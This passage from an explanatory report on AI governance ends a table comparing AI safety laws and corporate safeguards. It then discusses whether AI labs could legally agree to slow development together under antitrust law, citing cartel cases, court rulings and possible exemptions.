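| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Lawmakers change the law, but each lab changes its own framework | The attorney general, helped by whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | The duty to have a framework, though not its contents | Californians' safety |
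| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | As in California | A state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in California | New Yorkers' safety |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU lawmakers | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or limits on sales | The duty, while the model is on the EU market | Safety, rights and the EU market |
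| Conditions on OpenAI | Put safety before profit in safety decisions | OpenAI and the attorneys general | The Foundation's safety committee and the attorneys general | Court action | The conditions | The charity's mission |
| Anthropic's trust | Elect directors and approve some risk reports | Anthropic, its trustees and a large majority of shareholders | The trustees | Possible loss of a director's seat | The trust's votes | Anthropic's public purpose |
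| Anthropic's duties as a listed company | Tell investors the truth | Lawmakers and the market regulator | The regulator and shareholders | Damages and fines | The duty, while the shares trade | Investors |

### Could labs legally agree to slow down together?

A lab may legally slow down on its own, but labs that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce or when to release new products. In the United States, a company can be fined $100 million or more for joining a cartel, and its managers can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors might treat a public safety agreement less harshly, but customers could still sue for three times their losses. The possible penalty for slowing down together is far larger than SB 53's penalty for ignoring a safety framework.

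The fear of a cartel is reasonable. Suppose customers buy a billion AI tasks a month at $1 each, and competition from new models would soon cut the price to 60 cents. If the leading labs all postponed their new models for six months, customers would pay an extra $2.4 billion. The labs might sincerely want to improve safety, but labs that wanted only the money would behave the same way and give the same explanation.

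Companies have misused such agreements before. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

American courts are also sceptical of safety as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law presumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. Informal approval from the White House would probably not help either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Court held that companies were not immune just because officials had known about their scheme and tolerated it. The accord itself carries fairly little legal risk, since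 hiring auditors doesn't limit what anyone sells.

The case for an exemption from competition law rests on the race between labs. In Gan's model, racing labs refuse delays that they would accept under a common rule. If that is roughly right, competition law is blocking agreements that would make everyone safer. European law already allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh their harm to competition. In 1999 the Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because customers would save money on electricity and the environment would benefit.

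In the United States, the Defense Production Act could be adapted to allow AI labs to agree on a slowdown. Under the act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies when national defence is at risk, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose. A slowdown agreement could set the length of the pause, admit any lab that accepted the terms and forbid discussion of prices.

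But an exemption would only permit labs to slow down, not require it. Any lab could refuse to join, or could leave when a rival got ahead, much as Google was free to keep the cookies under its commitments to the CMA. A legal limit, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, would also bind the labs that didn't want it. It would need no exemption, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and competitors may lobby together for such a law. On the day he signed the accord, however, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI.
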